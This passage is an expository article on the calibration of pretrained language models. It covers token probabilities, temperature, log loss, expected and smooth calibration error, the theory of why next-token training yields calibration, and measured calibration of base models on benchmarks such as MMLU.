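# Calibration of Pretrained Language Models and Its Value for Generation and Inference

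## What does it mean for a language model to be calibrated?

A language model is a program that, given the start of a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes by sampling from these probabilities one piece at a time. The model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, outcomes to which it gives a 70% probability should occur about 70% of the time. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2023) traces the practice of checking calibration to weather forecasting, where a table from 1920 grouped six months of rain forecasts by their stated chance of rain and listed the share of days on which it rained for each group.

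Language models begin with pretraining, a long stage in which a neural network learns only to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. A base model has had no further training. According to *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), there is strong experimental and theoretical evidence that base models are typically calibrated when predicting the next piece of text. This needs an explanation, because pretraining has no explicit calibration target. The claim also needs to be more precise about which probabilities should match which outcomes.

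### Tokens, samples and temperature

The pieces of text are tokens: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens of thousands or more. For any text so far, the network computes a score $z_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{z_v/T}}$$

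This is the next-token distribution. The number $T$ is the temperature, which is 1 in ordinary training.

A distribution over single tokens is enough to fix a probability for any continuation, however long. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a continuation $y$ of $n$ tokens after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

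Suppose the prompt asks where the Eiffel Tower is, and the model gives "In" a probability of 0.5, then "Paris" 0.9, then a full stop 0.8. The reply "In Paris." has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. This is the probability of that exact wording, so it is a poor guide to how likely the model is to answer "Paris" in any form. The problem is clearer in long texts, since 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of less than one in a billion.

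Sampling from a model means drawing a token at random from the next-token distribution, appending it to the text and repeating. At temperature 1 the samples follow the model's own distribution, so "In Paris." should come up in about 36 of every 100 tries. Lower temperatures sharpen the distribution and higher ones flatten it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 move to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and to 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Other methods exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set that reaches a chosen total probability. Lecture slides from the University of Washington illustrate the reason with a sentence about Paris that pure sampling continues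 with "accordion Tuesday gravel". The example exaggerates what a good model does at temperature 1, but many individually improbable tokens can add up to a noticeable chance of drawing one of them. All these settings change the distribution, so a calibration result at one temperature may not hold at another.

### Log loss, entropy and KL divergence

The standard score for a prediction is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token that had probability 0.5 costs 0.69 and one that had 0.01 costs 4.61. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the log loss of a whole text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If text comes from a true distribution $p$ and the model's distribution is $q$, the expected log loss is

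$$L(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \log q(x)$$

Entropy is what this becomes when the two distributions are the same, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$. It measures how unpredictable the source is even to a forecaster who has the right probabilities. The gap between the two quantities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = L(p,q) - H(p)$$

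KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal. Expected log loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, which makes log loss a proper loss.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Let $p$ be a fair coin and $q$ a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 1.61, because half of the outcomes drawn from $p$ are tails, to which $q$ assigns a probability of only 1%. In the other order the divergence is only 0.64, because $q$ almost always produces heads, which are also common under $p$. When human text is the first distribution and the model is the second, the divergence heavily penalizes the model for whatever it fails to cover. If the order is reversed, the penalty is mostly for producing text that is rare under the other distribution.

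Training a modern assistant involves both orders. Pretraining minimizes log loss on human text, so human text comes first. The next stage is post-training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows why developers use it. A base model asked "What is the capital of France?" may just continue with more questions about capitals. Four post-training methods recur in the literature.

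- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen example responses.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to score well on a reward learned from human preferences between answers, usually with a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, the one that training started from.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective straight from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.
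- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check, such as a known solution to a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a program.

In the RLHF penalty the trained model stands first and the reference model second.

### Measuring calibration

The simplest case is a question with one right answer, where the model names an answer and attaches a confidence to it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted answer, $Y$ for the right one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

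$$\Pr(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Decision makers can use calibrated probabilities without adjusting them first. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who loses 0.1 by carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 by leaving it at home on a wet one. If they know the true chance of rain, the best rule is to carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 10%. If they have an imperfect but calibrated forecast, the same rule is still the best one that uses the forecast alone. If the forecast is miscalibrated, they would first have to work out how often it rains when the forecast is 10%.

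A reliability diagram shows calibration at a glance. It groups predictions into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy in each bin against the average confidence there. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal; points below it mean overconfidence, points above it underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the share of predictions in each bin:

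$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of predictions. For example, suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are correct, and another 50 at 60% confidence, of which 30 are correct. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9, so the gap is 0.1. In the second bin both are 0.6, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

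The calculation needs only a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Most benchmarks can supply both, but developers seldom publish the result. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, though OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 had included one.

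A weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. If 35 of the 60% answers in the example were correct, two bins would each have a gap of 0.1, and the ECE would be 0.1. With all 100 answers in one bin, average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be zero, because overconfidence in one half cancels underconfidence in the other. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves more generally that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can hide miscalibration but never create it.

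Very narrow bins make the estimate noisy again. If each bin holds a single answer, its accuracy is either 0 or 1, and a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 0.7 shows an average gap of about 0.42 between confidence and accuracy. For a test of whether a model is calibrated, the same work gives a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly $n\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{2N}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $\varepsilon$ is the size of the miscalibration and $N$ here is the number of bins, so using four times as many bins halves the ratio.

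More data does not fix every problem with ECE, as a small example from Gopalan and Hu shows. Two inputs are equally common, and the label is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other. A predictor that says 1/2 for both is perfectly calibrated. If its predictions shift slightly, to just under 1/2 for the first input and just over 1/2 for the second, the exact ECE jumps from 0 to almost 1/2, because each prediction now identifies a group whose outcome is certain. Binned ECE is also unstable, because it depends on the number of bins. An even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 1/2, which separates the two predictions and gives an ECE near 1/2, while an odd number keeps them together in the middle bin and gives zero.

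Smooth measures remove this jumpiness. Smooth calibration error is the largest mismatch between outcomes and predictions over groups whose membership changes gradually with the predicted value, whereas ECE in effect allows groups with sharp edges. If the predictions move by a small amount on average, the smooth error changes by at most twice that amount, so the nudged predictor counts as almost perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran offer a version that suits a diagram. It averages the outcomes over nearby predictions using bell-shaped weights, with the width set by a fixed procedure, and measures the distance from the diagonal. In one example they plot, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and the smooth measure is 0.138.

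It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Chidambaram et al. (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with a smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. A large difference in ECE between two models measured with the same bins is probably trustworthy, but small differences and comparisons across studies that binned differently are less reliable.

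### Calibration is not accuracy

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but tells the town nothing about any particular day. A second forecaster says 90% on a quarter of days and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. This forecaster is also calibrated and has the same overall average, but separates wet days from dry ones better, a quality called refinement.

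ECE is zero for both forecasters, but log loss averages 0.61 for the first and 0.33 for the second. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, also distinguishes them, at 0.21 and 0.09. Both are proper losses, which reflect calibration and refinement together. Another common statistic, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It depends only on ranking, so raising every confidence by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged but can make calibration much worse.

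Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. In 2017 Guo and colleagues compared a small image classifier from 1998 with a 110-layer network on the same task. The newer network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) treat accuracy and calibration as complementary because neither implies the other, though a model that predicted the true probabilities would achieve both.

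A model's calibration also depends on the set of questions used to measure it. A model can be calibrated over a whole test but overconfident on the test's medical questions, if those questions are few or if underconfidence on other questions offsets the error.

### Four things called calibration

In research on language models, "calibrated" can describe next-token predictions, the meaning of answers, the entropy of long text, or confidence stated in words. A model can be calibrated in one of these senses but not another.

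Next-token calibration is the most direct kind. Across many passages, tokens that the model gives a probability of 70% should come next about 70% of the time. When a multiple-choice question is answered with a single letter, that letter is the next token, so the same definition applies to the model's answers.

Answers to open questions can be worded differently but mean the same thing, as with "Paris" and "It's Paris". Semantic calibration therefore concerns the total probability of each meaning, which researchers estimate by sampling many answers and grouping those that agree. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are usually semantically calibrated when they answer briefly or in a sentence, but often aren't when they write out their reasoning first.

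Entropy calibration concerns long generated text. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025), a model has it when the entropy of its own generations equals its log loss on human text. Text with too much entropy tends to be incoherent, while too little leads to repetition. The notion goes back to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), which found that entropy per word rose as two models of the time generated text. A model can predict human text well at every step and still drift in this way, because it conditions on its own text when it generates. Entropy calibration also doesn't guarantee quality. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary equal probability would satisfy the definition exactly but write gibberish.

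Verbalized confidence, finally, is the "I am 80% sure" that a model writes in its answer. Those words are tokens like any others, and the 80% need not match the probability the model gives the answer itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that some models have good token probabilities but poor stated confidence, while others have the reverse. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds such a split inside the network. A well-calibrated estimate of whether the answer is right can be read off along one direction in the model's internal activity, but the confidence it states lies along another direction, nearly at right angles to the first (a cosine similarity below 0.04). Someone who reads only the written answer sees the stated confidence and not the well-calibrated estimate.

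## Why does next-token training tend to produce calibrated predictions?

During pretraining a base model gets no feedback on how often its 70% predictions come true. All it gets is the log loss on each token, so any explanation of calibration has to start there. Suppose an event has probability $p$ and the model gives it probability $q$. The expected log loss is $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its slope in $q$ is

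$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}$$

The slope is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when it is above, so the expected loss is lowest at $q=p$. Log loss is therefore proper, but some natural-looking losses are not, such as absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the outcome. If rain has a 60% chance, a forecast of $q$ has an expected absolute error of $0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q$, which is lowest at $q=1$. Training on absolute error would push predictions towards 0 and 1.

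A proper loss guarantees calibration only at its optimum, where the model predicts the true probabilities. No language model comes close to the true distribution of text, so using a proper loss does not by itself explain why language models tend to be calibrated.

### A best fit that is miscalibrated

Błasiok and colleagues illustrate this with logistic regression, a simple model that turns a number $x$ into a probability along an S-shaped curve, $f(x)=1/(1+e^{-(ax+b)})$. Half of the cases have label 0, with $x$ spread evenly between −3 and 1. The other half have label 1, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is therefore 0 when $x$ is below −1, 1/2 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. No S-curve can match these abrupt jumps.

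The curve with the lowest log loss has $b=0$, by symmetry, and $a$ of about 1.45. It gives a probability of 0.7 at $x\approx 0.58$, which lies in the overlap, where only half of the cases are 1s. It gives 0.85 at $x\approx 1.2$, where all of the cases are 1s. The best-fitting model is therefore overconfident in some places and underconfident in others.

Setting $a=0$ in the same family of curves gives a perfectly calibrated predictor, because it predicts 0.5 everywhere and half of all cases are 1s. But its log loss is 0.693, against 0.424 for the fitted curve, so minimizing the loss favors the fitted curve over the calibrated one.

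### Relabelling a model's own outputs

An easy repair is to replace every output below 0.19 with 0, every output above 0.81 with 1, and everything in between with 0.5. The log loss then falls to 0.347, and in this example the new predictions equal the true probabilities. The repair uses only the model's output, not $x$, but logistic regression cannot represent it.

Błasiok and colleagues prove that, for any strictly proper loss (one whose expected value is minimized only by the true probability), a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers the expected loss.

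1. Suppose the predictor is calibrated, and look only at the cases where it outputs $v$. The outcome occurs in a fraction $v$ of them, so $v$ is already the number with the lowest expected loss, and replacing it cannot help. The same holds for every $v$.
2. Suppose it is not calibrated. Replace each output $v$ with $\kappa(v)$, the frequency with which the outcome actually occurs when the model outputs $v$. Wherever $\kappa(v)$ differs from $v$, the expected loss falls.

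A model can therefore be calibrated even if its loss is far from the best possible, as long as one narrow kind of improvement is no longer available. Błasiok and colleagues call this condition local optimality, though the term usually means that the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights is zero.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, and nobody expects a network to apply an arbitrarily jagged relabelling. The useful version of the theorem therefore allows only gentle corrections, $\kappa(v)=v+\eta(v)$, where $\eta$ changes no faster than $v$ does. The post-processing gap, pGap, is the most that such a correction could take off the loss. On the other side of the comparison is the smooth calibration error, which in symbols is

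$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)=\sup_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(y-f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big]$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, 0 or 1, and $\eta$ is any function as gentle as those corrections, with values between −1 and 1. For squared loss the theorem states that

$$\mathrm{smCE}(f)^2\ \le\ \mathrm{pGap}(f)\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{smCE}(f)$$

The left-hand inequality matters most here, and its proof is short. If some $\eta$ has correlation $\beta$ with the errors, shifting each prediction by $\beta\eta$ lowers the squared loss by at least $\beta^2$. So if no such shift would lower a model's loss by much, its calibration error must be small.

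With log loss, a tiny change in a probability near 0 or 1 can change the loss a great deal, so the corrections apply to the log-odds, $\ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, which a network computes just before it produces the probability $v$. The bound is then $\mathrm{smCE}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{pGap}/2}$, where smCE is the smooth calibration error and pGap is the most that a gentle correction could reduce the average loss. For example, if no gentle correction could reduce the loss by more than 0.0002 nats per prediction (nats are the units of log loss with natural logarithms), the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

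### How large is an easy gain?

Consider a model that is 70% confident in a set of answers and right about 60% of them. Its expected log loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7-0.4\ln 0.3\approx 0.6956$$

If a model gives 70% confidence to yes-or-no predictions that are right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.6956 nats. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.6730, a difference of about 0.0226 nats per prediction. Even a constant 50% would do better than 70%, with a loss of 0.6931. The correction reduces the loss by the same amount per token if a model gives its top token 70%, is right 60% of the time, and divides the remaining probability among the other tokens in the correct proportions.

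The gain from fixing miscalibration shrinks quickly as the error shrinks. A model that says 61% when it should say 60% loses only about 0.0002 nats, roughly a hundredth of the loss from an error ten times as large. The gain is also small when the error is rare. If the ten-point overconfidence affects only one token in a hundred, fixing it lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 nats. Training on log loss therefore pushes hard against large and common miscalibration, but hardly at all against miscalibration that is small or rare.

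### Why large networks might make these gains

The theorem does not establish whether trained networks achieve all the gains available from relabelling, but Błasiok and colleagues offer three reasons to think they do. The most informal is that if a gentle correction would noticeably lower the loss, the developers of a leading model could add the few layers needed to compute it, train again and keep the improvement. This assumes that they would try it and that the retraining would find the correction.

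Another reason to expect calibration is that a bound on calibration error can be proved for an idealized form of training. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of the model's complexity, and a gentle correction to the model's predictions adds at most one unit. At the minimum, no such correction can reduce the loss by more than $\lambda$, because otherwise it would lower the total. For squared loss, this bounds the smooth calibration error by $\sqrt\lambda$. Extending this result to real networks depends on a popular but unproved hypothesis that ordinary training acts as if it included such a penalty.

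The last reason is a conjecture about stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights a little after each batch of data. Correcting a deep network's predictions may take only a simple change to its weights, which training would then find. Błasiok and colleagues call this speculative. It is most plausible for the simplest corrections. For example, if a language model is overconfident everywhere, scaling down its final scores can correct much of the overconfidence, with the same effect as raising the temperature.

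All three reasons depend on the network being flexible enough to correct itself, which logistic regression is not. This broadly matches which models are calibrated, but that pattern was known before the theory, so it supports the theory less than a successful prediction would. The theorem covers only yes-or-no outcomes, though Nakkiran and colleagues later extended the approach to whole answers.

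### Rescaling the probability of whole strings

A related argument reaches a weaker conclusion with less machinery. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, treat a base model as a distribution $\hat p$ over whole strings, such as documents, and compare it with the distribution $p$ of the training data. Choose a threshold and let $A$ be the set of strings to which the model gives a probability above it. Now multiply the probability of every string in $A$ by a factor $s$, and renormalize so that the total is 1 again:

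$$\hat p_s(x)=\frac{s\,\hat p(x)}{Z(s)}\ \text{ for } x\in A,\qquad \hat p_s(x)=\frac{\hat p(x)}{Z(s)}\ \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(s)=s\,\hat p(A)+1-\hat p(A)$$

Here $\hat p(A)$ is the total probability the model gives to the strings in $A$, and $p(A)$ is their share of the data. The expected log loss of the rescaled model is

$$\mathcal L(\hat p_s)=\mathcal L(\hat p)-p(A)\ln s+\ln Z(s)$$

The second term appears because a fraction $p(A)$ of the data gains the factor $s$, and the third because every string pays for the renormalization. Differentiating with respect to $s$ gives $-p(A)/s+\hat p(A)/Z(s)$. At $s=1$, where $Z=1$, this becomes

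$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

Suppose we multiply a model's probabilities on its high-probability strings, $A$, by a factor $s$ and then renormalize. At $s=1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is the model's total probability on $A$ minus the fraction of the data in $A$. If the two differ, a small rescaling in the right direction lowers the loss. They must therefore match at a local optimum, provided that small changes to the model's weights can produce something close to the rescaling. For example, if the model puts half of its probability on $A$ but only 40% of the data falls there, setting $s=2/3$ brings the model's share down to 40% and lowers the loss by about 0.020 nats per string.

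Matching masses are a very weak form of calibration because the test uses a single threshold, while ECE measures calibration at every level of confidence. A weather forecaster facing a similar test would only have to be right on average over all the days with a forecast above 30%, whatever happened at 50% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that has learned nothing about language can pass. They set the threshold at one divided by the number of plausible but wrong strings. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all plausible strings gives no string a probability above that threshold, so both masses are zero. The property is still enough for their lower bound on how often a base model makes errors.

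The proviso about small changes can also be hard to meet, because a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time. To rescale whole strings, it has to adjust each next-token probability according to how likely the finished string is to end up above the threshold. That may be easy for a one-word answer, but for a long document the model would need to predict its own continuation well.

### Small datasets, repeated text and unfamiliar questions

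So far, "loss" has meant the expected loss on new data, but training lowers the loss on the training data. The difference between these two losses explains the overconfident image classifiers of the 2010s. Developers trained those networks on small datasets for many passes, until they fitted the training images almost perfectly. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the training loss further, so training pushes every confidence towards 100%. That confidence is justified on the training images, but on new images the network might be right 75% of the time and still be close to 100% confident.

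Błasiok and colleagues expect both older and newer networks to be close to locally optimal on their training data. For language models, this implies more about new data than it did for older networks. Language models have usually been trained in about one pass over a huge corpus, so almost every batch is text the model has not seen before. The loss on such a batch, measured before the weights change, is a loss on new data, and a correction that reduces it should also reduce the loss on other text from the same source.

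This argument weakens when developers reuse data. Each extra pass makes a language model's training a little more like that of the old classifiers. Even a single pass includes some repetition, because the web has many copies of the same licences and famous quotations. The theorem can't be used to determine how many passes are safe, because it assumes that training minimizes the expected loss itself, as if the supply of data were unlimited.

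Local optimality on web text does not imply calibration on text from a different source, such as a hospital's records. Kalai and colleagues list differences between training and test text among the causes of error in language models. They give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, a question that may be rare in the training data and that some models may answer incorrectly.

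Calibration can fail even on text well within the training distribution, because a relabelling depends only on the model's output and not on the subject. Suppose that 1% of a model's 70% predictions concern medicine and come true 60% of the time, while the other 99% come true 70.1% of the time. The overall rate is 70%, so no relabelling can lower the loss, and the model remains ten points overconfident on medicine. The network can distinguish medical text from other text, so training can correct this error, but doing so lowers the average loss over the whole corpus only slightly.

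### Splitting log loss into calibration and refinement

The relabelling $\kappa$ also shows what a given log loss consists of. Take all the cases in which the model outputs $v$. The outcome occurs in a fraction $\kappa(v)$ of them, so the average loss there is the entropy of a coin with that chance of heads plus the KL divergence from that coin to the model's. Averaging over all outputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log loss}]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\kappa(f)\,\|\,f)\big]}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(\kappa(f))\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

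The calibration part of the loss is the amount that would be removed by replacing each predicted distribution with the actual outcome frequencies across the cases that received it. This part is zero for a calibrated model. The refinement part is the loss that remains. It is small when the model's outputs separate the cases well, and it cannot fall below the entropy of the outcomes given the model's full input.

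In the logistic example, the constant forecast of 0.5 has a calibration part of zero and a refinement part of 0.693. The fitted curve lowers the refinement part to 0.347 but raises the calibration part to just under 0.08. The total loss still falls, so log loss can improve while calibration gets worse.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models on a held-out part of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average log loss per token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that it measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks. It fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric mean of the probability the models assigned to the correct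 token thus rose from about 37% to 47%.

The decline in loss has also sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the record. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in early December, includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time.

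A ten-point overconfidence on every token would raise the loss by 0.0226 nats per token, about as much as the loss of OpenAI's models fell in a year at the slower rate. A developer that tracks its loss this closely would have good reason to look for an error of that size. A one-point error would raise the loss only about a hundredth as much and could easily escape notice.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's numbers may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Fewer, longer tokens raise the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. The held-out set is also small, and thezvi reports a worry, which he does not share, that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset with OpenAI's tokenizer,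 which makes the two companies' results easier to compare.

OpenAI does not know the entropy of its code, so it cannot say how much further the loss can fall. The record shows that loss can keep falling, and even fall faster, after years of progress, but it does not show that calibration improved. If the models were well calibrated throughout, the whole decline came from refinement. If calibration got slightly worse, refinement improved by more than the loss fell. Telling these cases apart would require the predicted probabilities and outcomes for each token, and OpenAI published only averages.

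## How well calibrated are base models, and about text or about truth?

Calibration is easiest to check when the whole answer is a single token, as with lettered options. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran such tests at Anthropic on base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

### Lettered answers

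The prompts gave a question, a list of options marked (A), (B), (C), etc., and the word "Answer:". The questions came from BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tasks, and from several other tests, including MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The largest model's probabilities were close to how often the options were correct. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases. It was typically good with no solved examples in the prompt, and better with five. Across BIG Bench tasks, calibration did not noticeably correlate with accuracy, so it was not especially bad on hard tasks.

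Calibration was better when the model answered with an option's letter than when it had to write out the option in full, as in BIG Bench's default format. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated answers from a model that never sees the options, because its probability would be split among different wordings of the same answer.

They also tried replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply, and even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. Adding as many as 20 solved examples to the prompt did not help. The examples should have helped if the option's low probability simply matched the training text, where exam writers may seldom make "none of the above" the right answer.

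In another test, researchers gave the model one proposed answer and asked it to choose between (A) true and (B) false. Half of the proposed answers were right. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. Models had more trouble judging answers sampled from their own output. If the prompt contained no examples, the probability they gave to "true" usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, the probabilities were reasonably calibrated, and answers that received more than 50% were far more likely to be correct than the rest.

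### Smaller models and unfinished training

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied Pythia, a family of eight open base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. On 100,000 passages of general text, ECE for the next token was below 0.1 at every size and differed little between the smallest and largest models. Size mattered more for factual recall, which they tested on tokens that begin the name of a person, place or other entity in Wikipedia text. The larger models predicted these tokens more accurately and were better calibrated on them.

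On MMLU, all eight models were only slightly better than chance, but ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of what they cannot do. The larger models' answers could also just be closer to uniform guessing, since a model that gave each of the four letters 25% would be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

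Across checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE on general text dropped very early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, as one would expect if training removes large, common miscalibration first.

### Current base models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the letter test on MMLU with six recent open base models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. ECE was 0.066 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.057 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.043 for Qwen3 4B and 0.040 for Qwen3 30B, and 0.062 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.103 for Gemma 3 27B. The larger Gemma model answered far more questions correctly than the smaller one but was worse calibrated, so calibration does not always improve with size.

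These figures count the probabilities of all four options, while Kadavath and colleagues computed ECE from the top option only. The difference can be large. Suppose a model gives its top letter 80% and is right 70% of the time, with the rest spread evenly over the other letters. The top-option ECE is 0.10. Each of the other letters has a probability of 6.7% and is right 10% of the time, so the ECE over all four options is

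$$\tfrac14(0.10)+\tfrac34(0.033)=0.05$$

How a tester obtains the confidence matters even more. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found an ECE of only 0.018 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 22,267 trivia questions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which had models sort requests by what the user wanted, found 0.396 for the same model.

| Source of the confidence (Llama 3.1 8B base) | Test | ECE | Study |
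|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities | Trivia | 0.018 | *The Alignment Paradox* |
| Probability of each answer letter | MMLU | 0.066 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | MMLU | 0.191 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | MMLU | 0.316 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
| A written percentage | MMLU | 0.348 | Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues |
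| An approximate measure for free text | Sorting requests | 0.396 | *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* |

The best and worst figures both need careful interpretation. A geometric mean of token probabilities is not the probability of the whole answer. The reply "In Paris." had a probability of 0.36, but its geometric mean would be 0.71. The free-text measure is only an approximation, as its authors acknowledge. The four MMLU rows are easier to compare, and they show the same model's calibration ranging from fairly good to very poor depending on the question about its confidence.

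### Where prompted models do badly

Putting examples in the prompt does not reliably improve calibration either. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested the first LLaMA models on text classification. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.083 with no examples, 0.163 with one and 0.080 with eight. On news topics, a single example cut its ECE from 0.261 to 0.043. On a third dataset, CB, the 13-billion-parameter model's ECE rose from 0.029 with no examples to 0.257 with one, and was still 0.216 with eight. *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found that when labelled data were scarce, miscalibration occurred under every learning method tested, including prompting with examples.

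Chen, Yuan and colleagues, in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), dispute that larger or pretrained models are better calibrated. In their experiments, confidence kept rising during training whether or not the predictions were right. But they trained the models for particular tasks, often on limited data, which is closer to how the overconfident image classifiers were trained than to a single pass over web text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a wider survey, compared 30 models and found that the relation between accuracy and calibration depended heavily on the task.

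Rewording a question changes the answers too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 12 answers per question from the base version of Llama 2 7B, six for each of two wordings. They estimated that if wording had no effect, differences between wordings would account for about 17% of the variation in answers. The actual share was 34% on one set of trivia questions and 26% on another. Spreading the samples over more wordings barely improved how well the model's uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones. Cox and colleagues call this calibration, but they measure it with AUROC, so their results don't show whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time under every wording.

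### Why should matching text match the truth?

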